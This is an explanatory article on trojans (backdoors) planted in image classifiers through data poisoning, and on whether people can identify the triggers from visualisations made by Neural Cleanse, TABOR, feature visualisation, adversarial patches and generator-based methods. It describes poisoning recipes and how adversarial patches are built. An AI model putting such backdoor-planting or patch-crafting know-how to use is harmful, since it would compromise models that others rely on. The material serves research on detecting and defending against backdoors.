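# Human identification of neural network trojans from feature-synthesis visualisations

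## Trojans, triggers and the task given to people

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden association that an attacker deliberately plants in a neural network between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and a wrong output. The network gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves as its owner expects. One way to look for a trojan is to use the network to generate images that produce the wrong output, hoping that the trigger will be visible in them, and then ask people what they see. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often people identify the right trigger from such images, and people have often done no better than guessing.

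Most of this work uses image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "goose" or "wallet". The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Many layers of computation connect the pixels to the logits. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers in these inner layers are called latent activations, or latents, and form the network's internal description of the picture. These classifiers are usually trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

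### Planting a trojan

The standard way to plant a trojan is data poisoning. The attacker takes a small share of the training pictures, makes sure they contain the trigger, and labels them as the target class, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels, whether those labels are true or false. The easiest way to fit the false labels is to learn the trigger.

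In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this on traffic signs. Their network recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a special sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as a speed-limit sign. They were concerned with customers who pay someone else to train a network or download a trained one, and so never see the training data.

An attacker can plant a trojan by changing only the labels of training images, without altering any pixels. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used a ready-made object detector to find ImageNet photographs containing a fork, and relabelled about one photograph in every 1,500 as "cicada". They then trained an existing classifier, a ResNet-50 (a common network with 50 layers), for two more passes over the data to teach it that any picture containing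 a fork shows a cicada. The network learned this rule only partly, classifying 30.8% of fork photographs kept out of training as "cicada". Casper and colleagues point out that the association is less unusual than it sounds, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with classes of food.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well a poisoning has worked. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses $f$ for the network and $T(x)$ for the picture $x$ with the trigger added. The attack success rate is the probability that $f(T(x))$ equals the target class. The 30.8% for forks is an attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network labels an ordinary picture correctly. An attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy.

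### What can serve as a trigger

The fork is a natural-feature trigger, an object that really appears in the photograph. Casper and colleagues planted it and eleven other triggers, including patches and styles, for a survey of a thousand people.

A patch trigger is a small image, such as a smiley face, pasted into a picture. The researchers used patches of 64 by 64 pixels in pictures of 224 by 224, about 8% of the area. They varied each patch's colours and added noise, then pasted it at a random position. They also blurred its border. Without the blur, the network might have learned to react to any sharp-edged square rather than to the smiley face.

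A style trigger changes the texture of the whole picture, so it has no single location. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, can make a photograph of a piggy bank look as if it were made of jellybeans, and the network then labels it "ruler". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a related trigger, a colour filter such as a sepia tone over the entire image, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. They note that it undermines the many search methods that assume a compact trigger.

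Triggers also differ in scope. A universal trojan works on any picture, while a class-universal trojan works only on pictures of one source class. For example, a green star pasted onto a wallet makes the network classify the picture as "orangutan", but the same star on a picture of something else should change nothing. To teach the network that restriction, Casper and colleagues matched every poisoned picture with a picture from another class that carried the same trigger and kept its correct label. Reese and colleagues used the same method for what they call class-conditional triggers, and also used triggers that work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. Each added condition is another thing that someone searching for the trojan has to get right at the same time.

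The triggers in the survey were all deliberately chosen to be things that members of the public would recognise. This leaves out much of what worries security researchers. The review by Abbasi and colleagues also covers faint patterns blended into the whole image and slight geometric warps, which a viewer may not notice at all. Nobody can name such a trigger by looking at it, however well a method recovers it.

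### Why a clean test set misses it

People usually check a classifier by running it on a test set of correctly labelled photographs that were not used in training. Gu and colleagues included this check in their model of the attack. The customer accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed figure, so the attacker's first requirement is to reach that figure. Poisoning makes this easy because only pictures with the trigger are given false labels. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by less than 1%. In the network with twelve trojans, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, but a customer who never had the earlier version has nothing to compare it with.

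A smiley face with blurred edges is very unlikely to appear in a test photograph, so the test score doesn't measure how the network responds to one. Forks do appear in test photographs. If they are as common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as the relabelled pictures were in training, about 33 photographs contain a fork, and at a success rate of 30.8% the network labels about ten of them as cicadas. Those ten errors are hard to notice among the thousands that even a good classifier makes on that set. The accuracy figure gives no reason to suspect forks, though someone who already suspected them could find the errors in an afternoon.

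Reese and colleagues write that when a network keeps misclassifying one category, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a trojan or bad training. They add that false alarms of this kind were a major problem throughout TrojAI.

### Detecting, reconstructing and naming

People use "finding a trojan" for several tasks, and success at one of them does not carry over to the next.

Detecting a trojan means deciding whether a network contains one, which can be done without knowing the trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, a 2024 paper, presents a detector that uses only the network's weights and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the network's outputs. It classifies the network as trojaned or clean but doesn't identify the trigger, such as a fork.

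Reconstructing a trigger means producing an input pattern that causes the wrong output. In TrojAI the teams did this by trigger inversion, which repeatedly adjusts a pattern until it makes the network assign images to a suspected target class. They used it mainly to detect trojans, since a planted trigger tends to be smaller and easier to recover than a pattern that has to exploit a clean network. On the programme's image classifiers, the inversion methods reached AUC values between 0.61 and 0.93. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned network above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Good scores did not always depend on an accurate reconstruction. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text classifiers, scored around 0.9 although it recovers only a list of likely trigger words and does not try to find the exact trigger.

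A pattern that works may also have little to do with the trojan. Clean networks too have adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network, and Reese and colleagues describe trojans and adversarial examples as very similar in behaviour. If a patch reliably turns pictures into cicadas, it may be exploiting the trojan or a weakness that the network had all along. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also shows that patterns which look quite unlike the planted trigger can activate a trojan just as reliably.

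People look at the reconstructed images and try to name the trigger or pick it from a list. The trigger might be a fork, a clownfish or wood grain. A swirl of coloured noise that makes the network output "cicada" every time is a complete success as a reconstruction, but it doesn't help a person identify the trigger.

Most research on defences does not study this task. Abbasi and colleagues list detection, reverse-engineering, repair and formal guarantees as a defender's typical aims, none of which involves a human reader. This is also true when the triggers are everyday objects. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) tests networks with 50 triggers drawn from sunglasses, bow ties, fake moustaches, hats and masks. An algorithm finds a candidate trigger for each possible output label, and the verdict on the network depends partly on how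 often the candidate fools it.

Naming the trigger is still useful. Somebody who knows that the trigger is a fork can test the network on photographs of forks, or search the training data for mislabelled ones. Casper and colleagues also wanted people to name the trigger because they were testing whether tools for interpreting networks help people find faults that nobody has told them about. There is usually no way to check a person's answer about a real fault, but an experimenter can check an answer about a planted trojan because the trigger is known.

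### Attribution needs a picture of the trigger

The most common tools for interpreting image classifiers are feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, which mark the parts of a given image that mattered for the output. Feature synthesis methods start from the network and a target class, and construct or assemble inputs that produce that class, so they don't need an image that already contains the trojan's trigger. If a trojan makes a network classify images of forks as cicadas, an attribution method might highlight the fork in a photograph that contains one, but it can't reveal the trojan from photographs without forks.

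In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested attribution under conditions that favoured it, using images known to contain a trigger. They inserted patch triggers into 100 source images and applied 16 attribution methods from Captum, a public software library, to two trojaned networks, the ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19. Ten of the methods use gradients, which measure how much the target score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The other six cover, remove or shuffle parts of the image and record how the score changes.

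Each method yields a map with a value $a_i$ between −1 and 1 for every pixel $i$. The true answer is a mask with $m_i = 1$ where the patch lies and $m_i = 0$ elsewhere. The score is the pixel-wise Pearson correlation between the two,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the picture. A map that is uniformly high on the patch and uniformly low everywhere else scores 1, and a map with no linear relation to the patch's position scores 0. For comparison they also scored a plain edge detector, which marks the places where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector makes no use of the network at all, so a method that cannot beat it has given no sign, on this measure, of knowing what the network responded to.

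Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Saliency (the plain gradient), feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did modestly better on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion, an old and simple method, slides a blank rectangle across the picture and records where this lowers the score. It suits compact patches, but Casper and colleagues warn that it is known to have trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features. It would presumably fail on a style trigger, but the test used only patches.

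The result agrees with an earlier one by Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), who tried seven explanation methods on trojaned networks in *What Do You See?* and found that one could identify entire triggers with high confidence. It is less certain how far either test reflects the methods themselves. The correlation is higher when a map fills in the whole square, so if a network reacts mainly to the eyes of the smiley face, a map that accurately marks the eyes scores poorly.

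An attribution method's score also depends on its settings. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) scored nine methods differently, by replacing the pixels each method ranked highest with those of the clean picture and checking whether the wrong label went away. Gradient-based methods did consistently better when they ignored the sign of the values, and results also depended on whether the methods explained logits or probabilities. Some of the weak scores in 2023 may therefore come from how the maps treated negative values. Surprisingly, more visible triggers were no easier to locate. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding, so their benchmark cannot confirm or overturn occlusion's success, the only clear one in the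 2023 test.

The main obstacle, which better settings would not remove, is that the attribution method needs a picture containing the trigger. In all three tests, the experimenters knew the trigger and put it in the picture before running the method. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network has no such picture and would first have to get one from the network.

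## Images optimised from scratch: trigger reconstruction, feature visualisation and adversarial patches

Feature synthesis uses the same calculation that trains a network, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the score of the target class. Trigger reconstruction, feature visualisation and adversarial patches all start from random numbers and do not use the trained image generators or photograph collections that some later methods rely on.

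### Gradient ascent on an input

Suppose the target class is "cicada", and write $z_k(x)$ for the logit of that class on a picture $x$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The procedure fills this list with random values and runs the network forward to get $z_k(x)$. It then runs the calculation backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the logit for each of the 150,528 numbers. Every number then moves a small step in the direction that helps:

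$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x z_k(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The new picture goes through the network, and the cycle repeats.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 optimisation steps for most of their images. They got better-looking results by raising a class's logit than by raising its softmax probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the other classes' logits, which need not make the image look more like the target class. Olah et al. add that the softmax may also be harder to optimise through.

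Without further conditions, the procedure reaches a very high logit but produces a picture that is useless to a viewer. Olah and colleagues describe it as a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns. The gradient helps to explain why. If $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th number, a small change $\delta$ to the picture alters the logit by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Changing every number by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of $g_i$, therefore raises the logit by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With 150,528 terms, this sum can be large even when no single change is visible. No term in it depends on neighbouring pixels changing together, so the procedure doesn't favour outlines, edges or the tines of a fork.

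The design of the networks makes this worse. Many of their layers skip positions as they scan the picture, or merge neighbouring values into one. Calculating the gradient backward through these layers gives it a checkerboard pattern, and each optimisation step adds some of that pattern to the picture. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the noise, but they connect it with adversarial examples. They also found that optimising for long enough reveals some of what the network detects, though the noise still dominates.

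Every usable method therefore restricts the search with a prior, an assumption about what the picture should look like. Olah and colleagues arrange priors on a spectrum. With no prior, the search returns adversarial noise. The strongest prior allows only real photographs from a dataset, so the search cannot find anything the dataset lacks. Penalties on fine detail lie between these extremes, as does the requirement that a picture still affect the network in the same way when it is shifted or rotated. Stronger priors give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

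Stephen Casper described the same trade-off in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his experience, some synthesis methods are better at finding trojans because of their priors. But he said a tighter prior also makes a method less able to show how a network behaves on strange inputs, which is where a trojan is likely to be.

### Neural Cleanse: a mask and a pattern

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, assumed that a trigger covers only a small part of the picture. They did not optimise a whole picture. They optimised a change that one can apply to any picture, and described it with two arrays. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

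$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, p_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ is red, green or blue. Where the mask is 1 the pattern covers the picture completely, and where it is 0 the picture stays as it was. The triggers that attackers had used until then needed only these two values. Wang and colleagues allowed the values in between so that gradient steps could grow or shrink the mask gradually.

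The optimisation looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures, $y_t$ is the target class, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the network's probability for $y_t$. The second sum is the size of the mask. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mask's size counts relative to the loss, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the run so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still changed to the target class.

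A defender who doesn't know the target class has to repeat this for every class and then look for one whose mask is suspiciously small. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the search took about 5.2 hours. Casper and colleagues didn't need to search because they had planted the trojans and could run each method directly on the target class.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs simple triggers fairly well. Wang and colleagues planted white squares in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The reconstructed triggers appeared in the same corner but were slightly too small and missing some pixels. In the networks trained on colour images, many of the reconstructed pixels were also not white. The largest square covered 576 pixels, and its recovered mask had a size of only 171.

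The match was much worse on two face-recognition networks trojaned by another method, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular inner neurons. One trigger was a square with a mask size of 3,481, and the other was a watermark of text and a symbol with a mask size of 3,598. Their reconstructions had mask sizes of 311 and 574, appeared in other parts of the picture and looked different from the originals. Even so, all six reconstructions changed more than 97.5% of pictures to the target class. They also excited the same neurons as the planted triggers. In the network with the square, the neurons most involved in the trojan had an average activation of 2.1 on clean pictures, 8.1 with the reconstruction and 17.1 with the original trigger.

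Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. A network may never learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and the size penalty removes any pixel the network doesn't need. Removing these pixels can make a trigger much harder to name. A smiley face, for example, may be reduced to two dark spots and part of a curve.

### TABOR's extra penalties

This kind of optimisation produces a candidate trigger even for classes that have no trojan. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected candidates from one clean and one trojaned traffic-sign classifier. Many of the false candidates were scattered specks or covered a large part of the picture. Others were a plausible size but hid the traffic sign that the network was supposed to recognise. Even correct candidates tended to cover the planted trigger and some of the area around it.

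TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. Writing $\bar p = (1 - m)\,p$ for the part of the pattern that lies outside the mask, the four terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(\bar p), \\
R_2 &= \lambda_3 s(m) + \lambda_4 s(\bar p), \\
R_3 &= \lambda_5\, \ell\big(y_x, f((1-m)\,x)\big), \\
R_4 &= \lambda_6\, \ell\big(y_t, f(m\,p)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

$E$ is the elastic net, the sum of two common measures of how large the entries of an array are, so $R_1$ penalises large triggers. $R_2$ penalises scattered ones through the squared differences between neighbouring entries,

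$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2.$$

$R_3$ blanks out the masked area and penalises the trigger if the network does not give the rest of the picture its true label, $y_x$. This penalises triggers that hide the traffic sign. $R_4$ shows the network the trigger alone on an empty background and penalises the trigger if the network does not predict the target class. This favours a trigger made only of the parts that matter for that prediction.

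Together the terms describe a small, compact object away from the middle of the picture that works independently of its surroundings. This matches the triggers Guo and colleagues considered, which were all geometric shapes or common symbols in the corners of pictures. They reasoned that a trigger in the middle might cover something important.

The trojans in the later survey fit this description badly. A fork can appear at any angle, in any size and in any part of a photograph. The class-universal trojans conflict directly with $R_4$, since the green star is supposed to work only on a picture of a wallet and so should do nothing on an empty background. This conflict may not have arisen in practice, because Casper and colleagues mention only penalties on the trigger's size and norm in describing their version of TABOR. They first reproduced the original results on small triggers and then retuned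 the weights for ImageNet. They also note that Guo and colleagues had found larger and more complex triggers difficult.

Style triggers needed a bigger change, because a style covers the whole picture and TABOR penalises exactly that. Casper and colleagues replaced the adjustable mask with a uniform one and relaxed the penalties. With a mask value of $c$ everywhere, the formula becomes $x' = (1-c)\,x + c\,p$, which lays the same transparent pattern over every picture. In style transfer, however, a jellybean texture follows the outline and shading of the piggy bank, so the change to any given pixel differs from one photograph to the next, and no single $p$ can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) criticise the whole family of methods on these grounds in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They argue that reconstruction in pixel space assumes a static pattern and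 fails on networks whose trigger is a change of style.

Casper and colleagues describe TABOR's images for their trojans as essentially random noise, with no recognisable features such as a handle or tines. TABOR's formulas suggest that this is because the smoothness term applies only to the mask and to the pattern outside it. Inside the mask, where the trigger should appear, no term encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar colours, so the optimiser can fill that area with the same adversarial noise that unrestricted gradient ascent produces. Neural Cleanse has the same gap, since it penalises only the size of the mask. Both priors constrain a trigger's position and size but put almost no constraint on its appearance. That is enough for a trigger such as a white square in a corner, which can be described mostly by its position and size.

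### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation drops the background photograph and looks for a complete picture that excites one chosen neuron as much as possible. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the picture $x$, the objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[a(t(x))\big],$$

where $t$ is a small random change and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over such changes. At every step, Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that works only when each speck falls on exactly the right pixel gains little from this average, while a shape that a person could recognise survives such changes easily.

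The rest of the prior comes from how the method represents the picture, or its parameterisation. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the method adjusts another set of numbers $\theta$ from which it computes the pixels, and the gradient passes back through that computation. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues explain in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) that, even with the same objective, the search could usually settle on many different pictures, and the choice of $\theta$ changes which of them it is likely to reach. Some choices also rule out certain pictures altogether. Casper and colleagues tested two parameterisations, both through the public software library Lucent.

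The Fourier parameterisation treats a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The adjustable numbers are the strengths of the waves. In outline,

$$x = C\, \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot \theta),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up, and $s$ rescales each wave. In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The rescaling takes account of this, with the result that a step of a given size changes broad shapes a lot and fine detail only a little. The matrix $C$ does something similar for colour. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, and $C$ builds in the correlation that Olah and colleagues measured in the training set.

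This is a weak prior because a sum of waves can represent any picture, including pure noise. The parameterisation only makes fine noise slower to build up. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it restricts the result or only speeds up the search. It seemed to reduce noise when all other restrictions were switched off, but their runs were still improving when they stopped, so they could not tell what a much longer run would produce.

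The second parameterisation uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that maps the coordinates of a pixel to its colour:

$$(r, g, b) = h_\theta(u, v).$$

Running $h_\theta$ on every position $(u, v)$ produces the picture, and optimisation adjusts the small network's weights. Adjacent pixels have nearly the same coordinates, so they usually get nearly the same colour, which makes speckled noise very hard to produce. Each weight also affects the whole picture, so the main shapes appear early in the run and the details later. Deeper CPPNs give finer detail.

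Mordvintsev and colleagues compare the results to light-paintings, which are made with beams of coloured light. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, criticise the same quality, calling CPPN images overly smooth and short of fine detail. This prior should suit triggers with large areas of plain colour, such as the smiley face, and do badly on wood grain. A fork is in between, because its general shape is simple but its tines are thin parallel lines with sharp edges.

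In both versions, the viewer may see fragments instead of the single object they expect. Mordvintsev and colleagues observe that optimising for a whole channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same feature at every position, fills the picture with copies of that feature. The last layers of a ResNet-50 similarly average over positions, so a network that responds to tines can give a high score to a picture covered in tines but containing no complete fork.

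### The target class or ten inner neurons

Feature visualisation requires choosing a neuron to visualise. The obvious choice is the output neuron of the target class, whose activation is the logit. If the network has learned to classify images containing forks as cicadas, a picture of a fork should raise the cicada logit.

A picture of a cicada should also make the network output "cicada". Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem with Casper. He imagined a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, except that 1% of the training data was a photograph of his own grinning face labelled as a dog. Showing the network a dog is the usual way to get the output "dog", so it would be strange if a synthesis method produced his face.

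Casper and colleagues' trojans make up more than 1% of their target classes. One photograph in 1,500 was falsely labelled "cicada", while about one in 1,000 showed a real cicada, since cicadas are one class among a thousand. After the poisoning, roughly two in five pictures labelled "cicada" therefore contained a fork. But the network had already learned what cicadas look like before it was trained on any false labels, and it learned the fork rule only partly. If insect wings raise the cicada logit faster than a fork does, gradient ascent on that logit will not favour the fork.

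Methods that paste a pattern into photographs have this problem too, but the photographs give them a background. Casper and colleagues used random photographs for the universal trojans and photographs of the source class for the class-universal ones. Feature visualisation has no background, so the search would have to produce both the wallet and the green star to show the orangutan trojan as the network learned it.

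Visualising inner neurons may show which features the network combines to reach its decision. If a neuron responds to tines and contributes to the cicada logit, its visualisation might show tines without an insect. Casper and colleagues looked for such neurons in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. They passed validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time and recorded how much the target logit rose. They kept the ten neurons that raised it most on average.

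In a ResNet-50 the logits are weighted sums of the penultimate activations,

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j,$$

so doubling $a_j$ adds exactly $w_{kj}\, a_j$ to the logit. The ten chosen neurons are therefore the ones with the largest $w_{kj}\, \bar a_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the neuron's average activation over the validation photographs. This rule has an awkward consequence. A neuron that responded only to the smiley face would be inactive on nearly every validation photograph. Its average would be close to zero, and the rule would reject it even if it had a very large weight. Forks do occur in the validation set, but rarely, so a neuron specific to forks would also score low. The rule favours neurons that are often active on ordinary pictures and that count in favour of the target class, and there is little reason to expect those to be the trojan's.

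Casper and colleagues offer two other reasons why inner neurons may be less informative than the target neuron. Networks generally recognise a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single neuron has to represent "fork". Visualising ten neurons also shows the viewer ten different things, most of which have little to do with the trigger. Olah and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to a mixture of things, such as one for cats, foxes and cars. An accurate picture of such a neuron would still confuse anyone trying to name one object.

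A shape that recurs across ten pictures of the target neuron is a clue for the viewer, because all ten are attempts to visualise the same thing. Pictures of inner neurons needn't have anything in common. The standard code also sometimes failed to optimise an image for an inner neuron, and where all ten runs for a neuron failed, Casper and colleagues displayed a plain grey square.

### Adversarial patches

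An adversarial patch is a small image that makes a classifier output a chosen class when someone places it in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed it as an attack on ordinary networks with no trojan. They write $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the picture that results from applying a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch $p$ and pasting it into the picture $x$ at location $l$. The best patch for the target class $\hat y$ is

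$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

The average runs over training pictures, transformations and locations. In practice, each step samples a few of these at random, pastes the patch in, and uses the gradient to change only the patch's pixels. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against several patches at once, still gives the objective in the same form.

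Casper and colleagues also used a smoothness penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. In its common form, the quantity to minimise is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(|p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j}|\big).$$

They present this as following Brown and colleagues, whose published objective has no such term. Unlike the smoothness term in TABOR, this one applies to the colours of the trigger itself, so it favours soft areas of colour over speckle. Olah and colleagues point out that all penalties of this type discourage real edges along with the noise. This affects objects such as forks, whose tines consist almost entirely of edges.

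The prior thus favours a compact, fairly smooth object that works anywhere in the picture and at various sizes and angles. This describes the survey's patch triggers well, since Casper and colleagues pasted them at random positions. It fits a fork reasonably well but fits a style trigger poorly, because a patch changes only the area it covers.

A patch can meet all these conditions without looking like the trigger or any other recognisable object. Brown and colleagues showed a network a photograph of a banana on a table, which it classified as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. For comparison, they pasted a photograph of a real toaster into test pictures, and it was far less effective than the optimised patches. They argue that a classifier must choose one label for a scene with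 several objects, so it learns to use the most conspicuous one, and a patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If they are right, the best patch for "cicada" need not resemble a fork even in a network that has learned the fork trojan, because an exaggerated pattern unlike a fork may be more effective than a realistic fork.

Brown and colleagues also tried to disguise a patch by keeping its colours close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign. The patch still had much of its power to fool the classifier, so evidently a patch's appearance can vary a great deal and still produce the network's response. This affects what the survey's participants saw, because Casper and colleagues made 100 images with each method and kept the ten with the best loss. That selects for the strength of the network's response, regardless of whether a person could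 recognise anything in the picture.

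## Images made with a generator or chosen from photographs

Penalties on a patch's size and roughness do little to make it look like a real object. Three methods in the 2023 survey use photographs to get more realistic images. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen (RFLA stands for "robust feature-level adversaries") make patches with an image generator trained on photographs. SNAFUE searches a large collection for real photographs that affect the network in much the same way as such patches.

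### What a generator contributes

An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a generator called BigGAN on ImageNet. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which means the generator is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. BigGAN takes a class label as input, so it can produce a picture of a goose or a wallet on request.

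Someone who makes an adversarial patch with BigGAN adjusts latents, which are numbers inside the generator, rather than the pixels themselves. The generator's remaining layers turn these latents into something close to a photograph, so a small change to them may alter an object's shape, its colouring or the background behind it, whereas a small change to one pixel alters only that dot. A search over pixels most easily produces speckled noise, which is hard to get from a generator that has learned not to produce it.

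The same training limits what the generator can draw. Casper and colleagues chose natural-feature triggers that are not ImageNet classes, such as forks, so BigGAN has no labels for them. It may still have learned to draw forks as part of other scenes, since they appear in ImageNet photographs. It had less opportunity to learn a cartoon smiley face. Even within the 1,000 classes, Brock and colleagues could make the pictures more realistic only by making them less varied. They did this by drawing the random inputs from a narrower range.

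### RFLA-Perturb: changing the latents of a fixed generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, kept the generator's weights fixed and searched for a change to its latents. Write $G_\theta(z, \delta)$ for the patch that a generator with weights $\theta$ draws from the random input $z$ when $\delta$ is added to the latents of one inner layer. In Brown and colleagues' notation for pasted patches, the method solves, in outline,

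$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(G_\theta(z,\delta), x, l, t))\big] + R\big(G_\theta(z,\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the objective for an ordinary adversarial patch with $G_\theta(z,\delta)$ in place of the free pixels $p$. The gradient runs back through the classifier to the patch and then through the generator to $\delta$. Casper and colleagues also found that slightly changing the generator's input improved the results.

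The second term, $R$, always includes the total variation penalty on rough patches. Three optional terms "disguise" the patch, so that it looks like a real thing other than the target class:

$$R(p) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(p) + \lambda_2\, \ell_D(p) + \lambda_3 H\big(f'(p)\big) - \lambda_4\, \ell\big(\hat y, f'(p)\big).$$

Here $\ell_D$ is large when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's output, which is large when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. This term therefore favours a patch that looks like one definite thing. The last term favours a patch that the second classifier does not assign to the target class. Casper and colleagues got patches that were easier to interpret when the second classifier had been trained to resist adversarial examples.

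Feature visualisation left a problem open, which is that a picture of a real cicada also produces the output "cicada". The last term addresses this by penalising cicada-like patches, which pushes the search towards other things that have the same effect. The penalty works imperfectly. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as one when the patch fills the whole picture. But the crane has some of a pufferfish's patterning and colour, and Casper and colleagues suspect that these stand out more once the patch is shrunk and pasted into a scene.

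The comparison covered seven ways of making patches, from the full method down to plain optimisation of pixels. Each method supplied 250 patches that the network did not assign to the target class when it processed the patch alone. Pixel optimisation produced the least effective patches. This is surprising, because a search over pixels could in principle reach any patch that the generator can draw. The result suggests that the generator makes good patches easier to find. Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, gave an average confidence in that class of only 0.24%.

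### Checking that the visible object matters

A patch that shows a recognisable object may fool the network through something else, such as a faint texture the viewer overlooks. Casper and colleagues tested for this with copy/paste attacks, in which a person looks at the patches, guesses which object matters and pastes a photograph of that object into a new picture. If the network makes the predicted mistake, that is some evidence for the guess.

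In the main example, the patches were meant to make the network classify bees as flies. The patch made by pixel optimisation was full of fine patterns but contained no coherent object. The one made with the generator showed coloured circles, which the researchers interpreted as something like a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light beside a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

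The patches also depend on the pictures the optimiser pastes them into. For attacks that make a network classify Indian elephants as African elephants, the patches indicated that adding a blue object would work, and it did. Casper and colleagues found no sign of extra blue when they used feature visualisation on the two elephant classes, perhaps because the classes share so many features. This sensitivity to the background should help with class-universal trojans, in which, for example, a green star has an effect only on a wallet.

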